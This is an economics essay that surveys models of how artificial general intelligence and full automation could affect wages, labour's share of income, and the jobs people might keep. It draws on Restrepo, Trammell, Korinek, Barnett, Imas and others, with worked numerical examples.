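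Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for growth to continue. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that it is useful, but output can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, judicial work and academic economics as examples.

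Computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, for the following reasons:

1. Output can grow without limit, because even spreading compute evenly over every task would raise output in proportion to compute.
2. If only people did some bottleneck task, their numbers would limit how much of it got done. By definition, an extra hour of it would then become ever more valuable.
3. Compute does not become ever more valuable in its other uses. Once α has settled, adding more compute can only lower the value of an extra unit or leave it unchanged.
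4. At some point, compute is therefore worth more in the bottleneck task than anywhere else, and its owners move some of it there.

This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though that principle suggests that people and computers should specialise in different work. When a small country trades with a very large one, only the small country has to specialise. The large one makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. Computers are in the large country's position here, as they were when there were enough servers to diagnose patients.

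Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because compute has more valuable uses. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this possibility as a prediction, but Restrepo shows only that such work could exist and does not estimate how many of today's jobs it includes.

His first assumption is stronger than the growth result requires. Thompson and colleagues point out that AI doesn't have to be able to do everything, as long as the tasks it can do are enough by themselves for output to keep growing.

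*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the growth result. It argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI agents do, because unchecked agents produce work that looks useful but damages the economy. In Restrepo's framework, checking is another kind of work with its own α. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will ever be able to check one another reliably, which his first assumption requires.

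### From a product to a sum

Before full automation, people and compute make each other more productive, but afterwards each only adds to output. For example, an economy of 100 people might make houses from two kinds of work, design and building. Its output is √(design × building), so doubling both doubles output. Doing one person's work takes 1 unit of compute in design and 4 in building.

Suppose first that computers can only design. Once they can do all the designing, everyone builds, and

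output = √(compute × people)

More compute makes each builder more valuable, because there are more designs to build from. Now suppose that computers can do both jobs and that compute is plentiful. Then

output = (compute + 4 × people)/4

A builder now adds as much as 4 units of compute would, however much compute there is.

| | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
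| Computers can only design | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Computers can do both | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| Computers can do both | 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

This explains the title of Restrepo's paper, *We Won't be Missed*. If half the people stopped working, output would fall by half in the first row of the table but by only 0.02% in the last.

In the long run, the wage in Restrepo's model is

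wage = A × the largest α among the tasks the worker can do

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. In the house economy, A is a quarter and the largest α is 4, so the wage is 1. People earn most in the task that takes computers the most compute, because that is where they save the most. A builder who switched to design would save only 1 unit of compute and earn 0.25.

The formula gives an upper limit on the wages of people whose best task is supplementary work that computers don't do. If these people cost more than the compute needed to replace them, someone would automate the work.

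More efficient AI does not necessarily lower wages. If both tasks in the house economy needed half as much compute, each builder would save half as many units of compute, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 1. If only building needed less compute, with its α falling from 4 to 1, the wage would fall to 0.5. The wage stays up because computers are worse at building than at design, so it depends on the size of people's comparative advantage in building.

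### The ceiling in dollars

Suppose a server with eight AI chips rents for $20 an hour. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the speed of a current server of this kind at about 30 petaFLOP/s, where one petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. Each petaFLOP/s then costs about 67 cents an hour. The highest wage a worker could earn in competition with the server depends on how much compute is needed to match the worker.

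| Compute that matches one worker | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 petaFLOP/s | Less than 1 cent |
| 1 petaFLOP/s | $0.67 |
| 100 petaFLOP/s | $67 |
| 1,000 petaFLOP/s | $670 |

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how much compute would be enough to do what a human brain does. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 0.01 to 100 petaFLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 1 petaFLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than a million petaFLOP/s would be needed. Scaling up from artificial neural networks that imitate the retina gives a higher range, 10 to 100,000 petaFLOP/s, but he considers this weaker evidence.

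These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write. The minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the same job. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Restrepo cites estimates of 10 to 1,000 petaFLOP/s for the brain, which would put the ceiling on wages between about $7 and $670 an hour.

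The cost of running existing AI systems provides another check. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 could do a software task that takes a person an hour for $1 to $10, while an engineer would cost $50 to $100. In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) multiplies the chip time needed for an hour's work by the rental price and adjusts for how productive people are relative to the AI. This gives a ceiling on wages of $1 to $10 an hour where the work needs a leading model and 5 to 20 cents where a small one will do. The two $1 to $10 ranges match, but this is only weak confirmation because Zhu picked plausible inputs instead of measuring them. Both calculations apply only to work that AI can already do.

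Chips rarely run at full speed, which may be one reason these figures are higher than 67 cents. Epoch AI assumes that AI companies get 5–30% of their chips' rated speed when running models. At 10%, the 67-cent ceiling becomes $6.70. Newer chips also cost more than the round figure of $20 implies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $5.45 per chip-hour for the newest group in November 2026. Eight of these chips would cost about $44 an hour, raising the 67 cents to $1.45.

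A more serious problem with all of these figures is that they use today's price of compute, while Restrepo's formula uses A, its long-run value once computers can do everything. Suppose AGI arrived tomorrow and each petaFLOP/s could replace a worker who earns $35 an hour. A server that rents for $20 an hour would do $1,050 of work in that time. Firms would compete for servers and push the rent up towards $1,050 well before wages fell to 67 cents. The rent would then fall as factories built more servers, but in the model it stops falling at A. We can't infer A from today's prices, because today's computers can't do all kinds of work. So 67 cents is a poor forecast of wages, even if Carlsmith's best guess about the brain is right.

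### Why total wages need not fall

Labour's share of income tends to zero in the model because people's work saves only a limited amount of compute, while total compute keeps growing. If doing one person's work takes 1 petaFLOP/s, doing the work of all 8 billion people in the world takes 8 × 10^24 operations a second. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21. Total capacity would therefore have to double about 13 times to match people, and another seven times to bring the labour share below 1%.

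The starting figure, which comes from a 2023 estimate, is already too low. Epoch AI's numbers imply that the chips OpenAI used to run its models had roughly that capacity alone in 2025. But the difference is only a few doublings. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Lichtenberg compares this with 10^18 for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper that is the top of the range for a single brain.

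Total wages can rise even as their share of income disappears. Restrepo argues that workers could always recreate the old economy in a zone without AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved there and produced everything as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would make 1% of what the old economy made, which is also 1% of what it paid in wages. The rest of the economy would lose the output they had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise total output, the output lost must be at least as large as the output gained, so the workers' current wages are at least as high as wages in the old economy.

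This argument's conclusion applies only to workers as a group. Suppose 50 people in the house economy can only design and 50 can only build. Without computers, each earns 0.5. With full automation and plenty of compute, builders earn 1 and designers earn 0.25. Total wages rise from 50 to 62.5, but the designers' pay falls by half.

The argument also assumes an old economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could still lose from the move to full automation. In the house economy, when computers can do both jobs, everyone earns twice as much as they did without computers, but only a fifth of what they earned when computers could only design. Today's workers are closer to the design-only case, since machines already do much of the work and make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

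Finally, the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would also need land, energy and equipment, and its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Wages can also keep rising in a version of the model where computers do research. New knowledge makes each unit of compute more productive, which raises wages because a worker's pay depends on the compute they save. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and, as Jones and Tonetti assume, research has to expand eightfold each time knowledge doubles. In the long run, knowledge and wages would grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%. Wages would double every seven years, but the labour share would still fall towards zero because output would grow faster than wages.

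Growth does not explode in this version because Restrepo assumes compute expands at a steady rate. If some of the extra output were spent on more computers, compute could grow faster and faster. Thompson and colleagues therefore want future models to explain how much compute the economy produces instead of assuming it.

### Two ways to get there

The path to these long-run wages depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer. Restrepo describes two extreme cases.

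In the first case, AI could already do each task, but there is too little compute to make this worthwhile. Firms automate a task only once its wage has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Within each group of workers, they first automate the task that needs the least compute. Those workers then gradually move to their remaining tasks. Their pay can fall temporarily as they move, but total wages rise throughout.

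In the second case, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as researchers discover how. Until then, the people who do the task can earn far more than the cost of the compute that will replace them, because the economy needs their work and nothing else can do it. Once computers can do every task that a group of workers can do, those workers lose this premium at once.

The table compares the two cases in the house economy, where all 100 people can do both jobs.

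| Compute | Wage if computers can do both jobs from the start | Wage if computers learn to build only when compute reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000, just before the discovery | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000, just after it | 1 | 1 |

In the second case people lose 80% of their pay overnight, but they never earn less than in the first case, and for a long time they earn more. A sudden fall in wages can therefore follow a period of unusually high pay. People who had saved some of that pay would benefit, but those who had borrowed against it would be hurt when wages fell.

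The second case is much worse for people who can't change jobs. If half the workers can only design, they earn 0.035 each just before the discovery, while the builders earn about 7. Afterward, designers earn 0.25 and builders earn 1. Restrepo considers helping workers share these risks a central policy problem, because nobody knows whose task will be automated next.

Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the second case, citing the high pay of tradespeople whose work AI can't do. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. But a building boom would raise their pay even if AI had automated nothing, so this is weak evidence that they earn the kind of premium Restrepo describes.

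Compute seems to be scarce too. The median rental price in Sarı's newest group of chips has more than doubled since October 2024, although part of the rise may be due to changes in which chips were on offer. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two cases, with some tasks requiring better AI before they can be automated and others requiring cheaper compute.

Even a sudden discovery might lower wages for physical work gradually. Restrepo's second case assumes that the machines needed to use a discovery already exist. If researchers worked out tomorrow how to make robots do plumbing, factories would still have to build millions of robots, and plumbers would keep much of their premium until there were enough robots. Translators would have no such delay, because the data centres that could do their work are already running.

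## When full automation raises wages and when it lowers them

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much after full automation as they would in an economy without computers. In other models with equally conventional assumptions, wages stagnate or collapse. The results can differ because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, and full automation raises output while reducing the share. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on wages.

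Trammell argues that we can't determine from economic theory alone which effect is larger. Simplified versions of his models show why. Each has one worker and an amount K of capital, and machines can produce everything without the worker.

### Machines that still complement people

Suppose output is Y = (√K + √L)², where K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labour. If nobody works, output is K, so production doesn't require people. But people and machines still make each other slightly more productive. With one worker, the wage is 1 + √K.

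| Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

If machines were perfect substitutes for people, output would be K + L, where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, and the wage would stay at 1 however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as everyone else don't change wages once investors have supplied enough equipment for them, but those with different skills raise the total pay of existing workers. Even then, the existing workers whose skills are most similar to the immigrants' may earn less.

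Trammell argues that a robot able to do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity would not necessarily drive down that person's wage, because a kilowatt-hour that could do such valuable work would no longer be cheap. This is correct as long as production needs nothing else that is scarce.

If wages stop rising, the level at which they stop depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. Suppose output is √(equipment × workers), and a robot that can replace a worker takes 100 units of capital to build. Investors buy equipment until there are 100 units for each worker, which raises the wage to 5. After that, robots are as good an investment as equipment, and the wage stays at 5. If a robot took only 25 units of capital, the wage would settle at 2.5. In this model, robots that take less capital to build therefore lower wages, unless general productivity rises enough to compensate.

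Even if people and machines complement each other at first, they may not continue to do so. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI gets better at tasks as it accumulates data about them. When tasks complement one another, the economy does more of the work for which AI has little data, often work done by people. This may help wages in the short run, but it also produces the data AI needs to learn that work, so wages eventually stagnate.

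### A fixed resource

If machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need land, which is in fixed supply, adding machines lowers wages because it leaves less land for each worker. For example, if output is √(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers, the wage with one worker is 0.5 without machines, 0.05 with 99 machines and 0.005 with 9,999.

The square root exaggerates the fall in wages because it implies that landowners receive half of all income. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5%. The table shows how far the wage would fall at different shares if the combined number of workers and robots grew a thousandfold or a millionfold.

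| Resource's share of income | A thousand times as many | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% lower | 50% lower |
| 10% | 50% lower | 75% lower |
| 50% | 97% lower | 99.9% lower |

If land is the fixed input and earns 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that more machines lower wages only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 20, far higher than today's figure of one or less. Even slight differences between people and machines would therefore keep wages rising. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has the same formula, but its fixed input is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery. That capital earns about a third of income, which lowers the threshold to about 3. So wages are more likely to fall if other equipment doesn't keep up with AI than if only land is scarce.

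These calculations assume that the resource's share of income stays constant. If producers can't find ways to use less of it, the share rises towards 100% and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But a five-thousandfold increase is only about twelve doublings. If energy use doubled every 26 months, in line with Binder's estimate for an automated economy, it would match the incoming sunlight in about 27 years.

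Restrepo points out that even if scarce land lowered wages, total income from work and land would still rise. In the square-root economy, adding 99 machines cuts the wage from 0.5 to 0.05 but raises rent on the land from 0.5 to 5. A worker who owns the land is much better off, while a tenant loses 90% of their income.

### When machines take the workers' tools

Wages can also fall without a fixed resource. Suppose capital has two uses. It can equip workers, or it can produce goods on its own. Output is

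Y = A(1 − z)K + √(zKL)

where z is the share of capital that workers use and A is what a unit of capital produces by itself. Owners move capital between the two uses until an extra unit earns the same in both. This leaves one worker with 0.25/A² units of equipment and a wage of 0.25/A, so doubling A halves the wage. The table shows the results for 100 units of capital.

| A | Equipment left for the worker | Output | Wage |
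|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 21.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 40.6 | 0.63 |

For example, a builder might rent an excavator. If the excavator's owner could earn more by putting the same steel and motors into a machine that needs no operator, the rent goes up until the builder can only afford a shovel. More capital doesn't help the builder, because its owners put all of it into machine-only production.

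Trammell and Korinek call technology of this kind "labor-depleting". Wages still rise if human work improves fast enough, perhaps through better tools or methods. In the example, human work has to improve faster than A. If equipment accounted for a third of the value of human production instead of half, human work would have to improve more than half as fast as A. Trammell thinks this is an important way wages could fall. Nobody knows which kind of technology would improve faster, though owners of capital would have a strong incentive to develop machines that need no workers.

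This doesn't contradict Restrepo's result, because he compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, where workers have no capital to lose. Here they lose tools they were already using. A worker without tools would produce nothing in this economy, so a wage of 0.63 is still better than having no capital, though far below the original 5.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages might eventually fall too low to cover a person's food. He puts the chance of this at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, but expects that people could still live well on other income.

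In the short run, he worries that AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take far longer. Suppose ordinary capital earns a third of income. If the supply of labour, human and artificial, grew tenfold while other capital stayed the same, the wage would fall by 54%. Productivity would have to more than double to offset this. Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could well achieve that, and that AI would also help build the missing equipment.

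In the long run, he argues, innovation can't continue forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, a growing population of AI workers would compete for fixed supplies of land and energy. Population growth kept most people poor in the same way before the Industrial Revolution, but when wages fell below what people needed to survive, the population shrank and wages recovered. AI workers could keep multiplying as long as they earned enough to pay for their own upkeep, which might cost less than feeding a person.

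The argument assumes that AI can replace people in every task, that some essential resource stays fixed, and that innovation slows before the number of AI workers stops growing. A limit that applies somewhere within 30,000 years is very weak evidence about 2045. The earlier date depends almost entirely on the shortage of equipment, which investors would have a strong reason to fix. The later date is easier to defend if the economy doubles every couple of years, because it could then approach physical limits within a century.

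Barnett's argument is stronger if we measure wages in food instead of average goods. With a 5% share for land, a thousandfold increase in workers and robots lowers the wage by only 29%, but it raises land rents about 700-fold. If land accounts for 5% of the cost of bread, farmers can't use less of it, and other costs stay the same, bread becomes about 36 times as expensive, and an hour's work buys 98% less of it. If farmers could grow food with hardly any land, an hour's work would buy only about a quarter less than before. So the main uncertainty is how much food production would compete with AI for land and energy. Governments could also keep food cheaper by reserving land for farming, though this would somewhat reduce other production.

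### People and horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers with the farm horses that tractors had replaced. A year earlier, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), he had explained why past experience with machines might be a poor guide. He argued that earlier machines replaced human muscle, but computers were starting to replace the functions of the nervous system, first in simple mental work and then in more complex work.

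Horses fit Barnett's argument well. They could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has not approached zero since cars replaced them. This offers workers little reassurance, because that spending now goes to far fewer horses, and the number of people would not fall to match the demand for their work.

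The comparison with horses also fails because, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, people can own capital and vote for policies that protect them. A worker replaced by a tractor could become richer by owning shares in the tractor company, which a horse could not do. In the same passage, which DeLong (2015) reprinted in *Must-Read*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee also warn that the ownership of capital is very uneven.

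Owning shares doesn't make an hour of work more valuable, though. People could vote for policies that raise wages, such as reserving some jobs for humans, or for policies that provide income in other ways. So even if the comparison is right about what human labour would be worth, it could be wrong about how people would live.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh use their ranking of tasks by difficulty to model both the path to full automation and its result. The tasks complement one another, and wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation as machines take over harder tasks.

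Automating a task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The table uses the paper's formula to calculate the wage at two levels of capital per worker, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 units of capital | Wage with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
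| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With 10 units of capital, wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. With 100 units, wages peak at about 90%. More capital delays the fall in wages because there are enough machines to support the people doing the remaining tasks. When machines can do every task, a worker earns only as much as one unit of capital, however much capital there is.

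If there is no hardest task, so that some work always remains for people, wages can rise forever. In Korinek and Suh's main calculations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. At 9%, wage growth reaches its maximum of 18%, and at 15% it drops to 6%. Above 18%, wages collapse and then stagnate because automation outpaces investment. Jones and Tonetti estimate that past American automation proceeded at about 1.7% a year, well below the 9% at which wage growth peaks. Windows on Theory considers a pace far above the 18% threshold, with the number of human tasks halving every six months.

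If there is a hardest task, machines will eventually be able to do every task and wages will collapse, no matter how much people save. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. When they simulate it over five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves some tasks machines can't do. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that human labour had permanently lost its value.

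A fixed resource makes these results worse for wages. When Korinek and Suh give it 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks a year. The resource holds back investment, so automation eventually outpaces it even when there is no limit to how hard tasks can be. Automated research can instead raise wages without limit by making everything more productive. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two in one model, so their results don't show whether innovation would outweigh scarcity.

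They also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to maximise wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, the government would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have produced. Because that loss is so large, workers might be better off if the economy automated fully and the proceeds were shared.

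### Why the final wage is unknown

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to a low level, but Trammell objects that their method doesn't determine that level. Korinek and Suh choose a formula that roughly matches today's economy, then change it so that capital and labour become perfect substitutes. Different ways of making that change give very different wages.

Suppose the formula for output is

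Y = (K^ρ + p(qL)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily capital replaces labour, and p and q describe labour's contribution. If ρ is −1 today, output depends only on the ratio of p to q. An economy in which both are 1 looks exactly like one in which both are 3. Under perfect substitution, ρ is 1 and output becomes K + pqL. The wage is then 1 in one case and 9 in the other, and today's data can't tell us which to expect.

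Trammell writes that he confirmed with Korinek that the choice in the original calculation had no particular justification. The two repeat the criticism in their joint review, but they still consider the initial rise in wages robust, because automating a few more tasks today lets people concentrate on the work that machines can't do. Wages could fall later, but whether they do, and by how much, depends on how full automation comes about.

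### When a falling labour share raises wages

Before automation is complete, a falling labour share can be good for workers. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. If the labour share is above that level, automation can reduce it and still raise wages, because output grows by more than enough to offset labour's smaller share.

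They estimate that the labour share is too high in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to its fall. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

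These estimates depend on the units the economists use for capital, though a change of units shouldn't affect anyone's pay. In a simplified version of their formula, output per hour is k^(1 − λ), where k is capital per hour worked and λ (lambda) is the labour share. With $200 of capital per hour, cutting the share from 60% to 50% raises the wage by 42%. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.2 and the same cut lowers the wage by 29%. The problem is similar to the one in Korinek and Suh's calculation, because the formula doesn't establish what else stays the same when the share changes. The theorem is sound, but the estimates are weak evidence that more automation would raise wages.

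The theorem also requires the fall in the share to come from technology or investment. If firms reduce the share through monopoly power, wages fall without a compensating rise in output. A higher average wage can also hide losses for particular workers. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, pay for cognitive work grows more slowly than it would without AI, while other pay grows faster.

Autor and Kausik's result may not hold under full automation. For any given amount of capital per worker, their formula gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero, so reducing the share must eventually lower wages. Full automation would also add enormous amounts of capital, which could keep wages rising, as it does when output is (√K + √L)². But we can't tell from the historical data whether it would. Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.92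 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, which means that each limited the other's usefulness throughout the period. Full automation would remove that limit, though land or energy might become a new one.

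## Jobs that might remain without economic need

A job provides more than pay. Three hundred children might depend on a school cook for lunch, and the job also gives the cook a regular schedule, a recognised place in the town, and colleagues to talk to. If a robot kitchen can make the same lunch for less, the school has no commercial reason to keep paying the cook. The cook could still volunteer, which would preserve the schedule and the companionship, but the children would no longer depend on the cook because they would eat either way.

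Restrepo expects full automation to end this kind of dependence. "Work gave people the sense that they would be missed," he writes in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes. But he is writing about the whole economy, and a choir can miss its conductor even if losing the conductor doesn't change national output. The number of paid roles like this that remain would depend on how many customers want a person in the role and how many people would still take the work if they had another income.

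### Will customers pay for a person?

The economist Alex Imas expects large demand for human service. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses "relational sector" to mean work in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a doctor whose one remaining task is to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient.

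The argument depends on people spending a larger share of their money on some services as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI made manufactured goods cheap, people would have more money left for these services.

Imas points out that these sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about three in ten workers. Many of these jobs exist only because machines can't yet do the work, and hospitals and schools also employ people whom patients and pupils never meet. Imas acknowledges that settling the matter would require data nobody has collected on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person in each kind of service.

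Recordings replaced a lot of live music, including the musicians who accompanied silent films, but did not end the profession. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that the player piano dates from 1895 and recorded music from about the same time. The United States still has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown much faster than the number of musicians since 1900, so there are only about half as many per person.

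The essay's other main example, waiters, is weaker. The essay argues that tablets for ordering and paying have in theory automated the job, yet 1.9 million Americans still wait tables. But a tablet can't carry plates, so restaurants would need most of these waiters even if diners didn't care who served them.

### What people pay in experiments

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied how many copies existed and how much AI was involved. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21% more. They apparently felt that AI art could always be reproduced, whatever the seller promised. This is good evidence that people value a human origin in art, but the experiment didn't test whether they would pay more for a human nurse.

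The preference for human over robotic labor seems to depend on why people buy something. *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, reports six studies in which the preference was stronger for purchases that express something about the buyer. A couple might care whether a person made their wedding rings, but not their drill. Puntoni said in Knowledge at Wharton's *What jobs will AI replace?* that the preference might grow as machines do more.

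People can also say they prefer human work without paying more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a story written by ChatGPT, but told only half of them that AI wrote it. Those who knew rated the story as less authentic and more predictable, but gave up as much money and time as the others to read the ending. Surveys that only ask about preferences may therefore overstate how much human work people would pay for.

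### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the clearest case of a profession that survived after computers surpassed humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Trammell notes in his essay for Forethought that people still spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch computers. Spectators want to see how a person copes with pressure, much as they watch runners even though cars are faster.

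Chess players now rely on computers for work where only the answer matters, such as analysing positions and preparing openings. Most paid work is more like that analysis than like a championship match, because the customer wants a working boiler or a correct tax return. Few people make a living from chess, and few did before computers. The survival of professional chess shows that demand for human performers can last, but sport and performance would have to grow enormously to replace most other jobs.

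### Work that law or ritual reserves for people

A society can require a human to do a job even where customers would accept a machine. One reason is accountability, since citizens can vote out a mayor and a professional body can strike off a doctor, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for software. Another is legitimacy, since a defendant may accept a prison sentence more readily from someone who lives under the same laws. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

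Religious roles can have a similar protection. A Catholic mass requires an ordained priest, however well a machine could recite the words.

These reasons justify keeping some people in charge, but not a large number of jobs. The United States has only tens of thousands of judges. If AI drafted every ruling, a court might need far fewer judges, and one who approved hundreds of drafts a day would be accountable in name only. The law could prevent this by requiring judges to hear each case themselves, but that would make justice slower and more expensive.

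### When the machine version is much better

Trammell doubts that a preference for people will keep much of the world's income going to workers. His best argument is that time spent on something made by people can't also be spent on something made by machines. Suppose an hour at a human concert is worth 1 unit of enjoyment, and an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth 0.5. People go to the concert if they can afford it. If better machines raise the value of an hour of their entertainment to 3, going to the concert means giving up 3 units to get 1, so people would stay away even if the tickets were free. They still prefer human musicians in this example, but not enough to give up the better entertainment.

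The argument is strong for entertainment and weaker for services that take little of the customer's time, such as making a table by hand. Trammell replies that such goods use up other scarce things, since a handmade table takes the place of a better one. The argument also matters less if people want company itself. A lonely person might value an hour with a friendly human visitor more than any film, though perhaps not more than an hour with a good enough artificial companion.

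Trammell also points out that an economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. American arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%.

Imas answers that machine-made goods displaced artisans when most households were still short of basic goods, and that people will spend differently once basic goods are cheap. Imas points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell objects that billionaires can only choose among the goods that exist today. Rich people in medieval England also spent heavily on servants and performers, but their spending would have been a poor guide to how equally rich Americans spend money now.

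Trammell is more convincing than Imas about labour's share of income, because AI would keep inventing things to buy. But Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, and a small share of a very large income could still pay for many jobs. If income averaged $1 million a year per person and people spent 2% of it on human services, they would spend an average of $20,000 each. If half the population did this work and all of the spending went to wages, workers would earn an average of $40,000 a year.

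### Enough work for everyone?

That calculation assumes income is spread widely. If a few thousand people owned nearly everything, they couldn't personally use the services of hundreds of millions of others. Trammell adds that the very rich may compete over companies and investments instead of employing large household staffs.

Customers' limited time would restrict such work even in an equal society. If everyone spent 35 hours a week giving one-to-one service, everyone would also have to receive an average of 35 hours of it a week. Group services take even more customer time, because a class of 25 uses 25 hours of pupils' time for each hour of the teacher's. The limit is eased by preparation and craft work, which take no customer time, and by children and sick people, who need many hours of care. Even so, a society could probably give everyone a job in personal service only if people worked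 much shorter weeks.

Pay could also fall if too many people moved into the same work. Gijs, in *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market …*, describes displaced workers opening artisan bakeries. Demand for such bread is limited, so each new bakery lowers the price until some can't make a profit. Customers who have stopped working can also bake their own. Most bakers might earn little, though famous ones could still do well, as star performers do now.

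EIG's essay proposes a wage subsidy, under which the government would top up low pay. This would help if customers wanted human service but wouldn't pay enough for someone to live on. People with another income could accept low pay without a subsidy. For example, a person who enjoys baking and doesn't need the money can sell bread for little more than the cost of flour, but this makes it harder for bakers who need the income to earn a living.

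### What people do with money they didn't earn

Lottery winners provide some of the best evidence on whether people would still want jobs, because chance decides who wins. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) compared winners' tax records with those of people who won later. For each $100,000 won, the share of winners with a job fell by 3.7 percentage points. Poorer winners were more likely to stop working altogether, while richer ones gave up more earnings.

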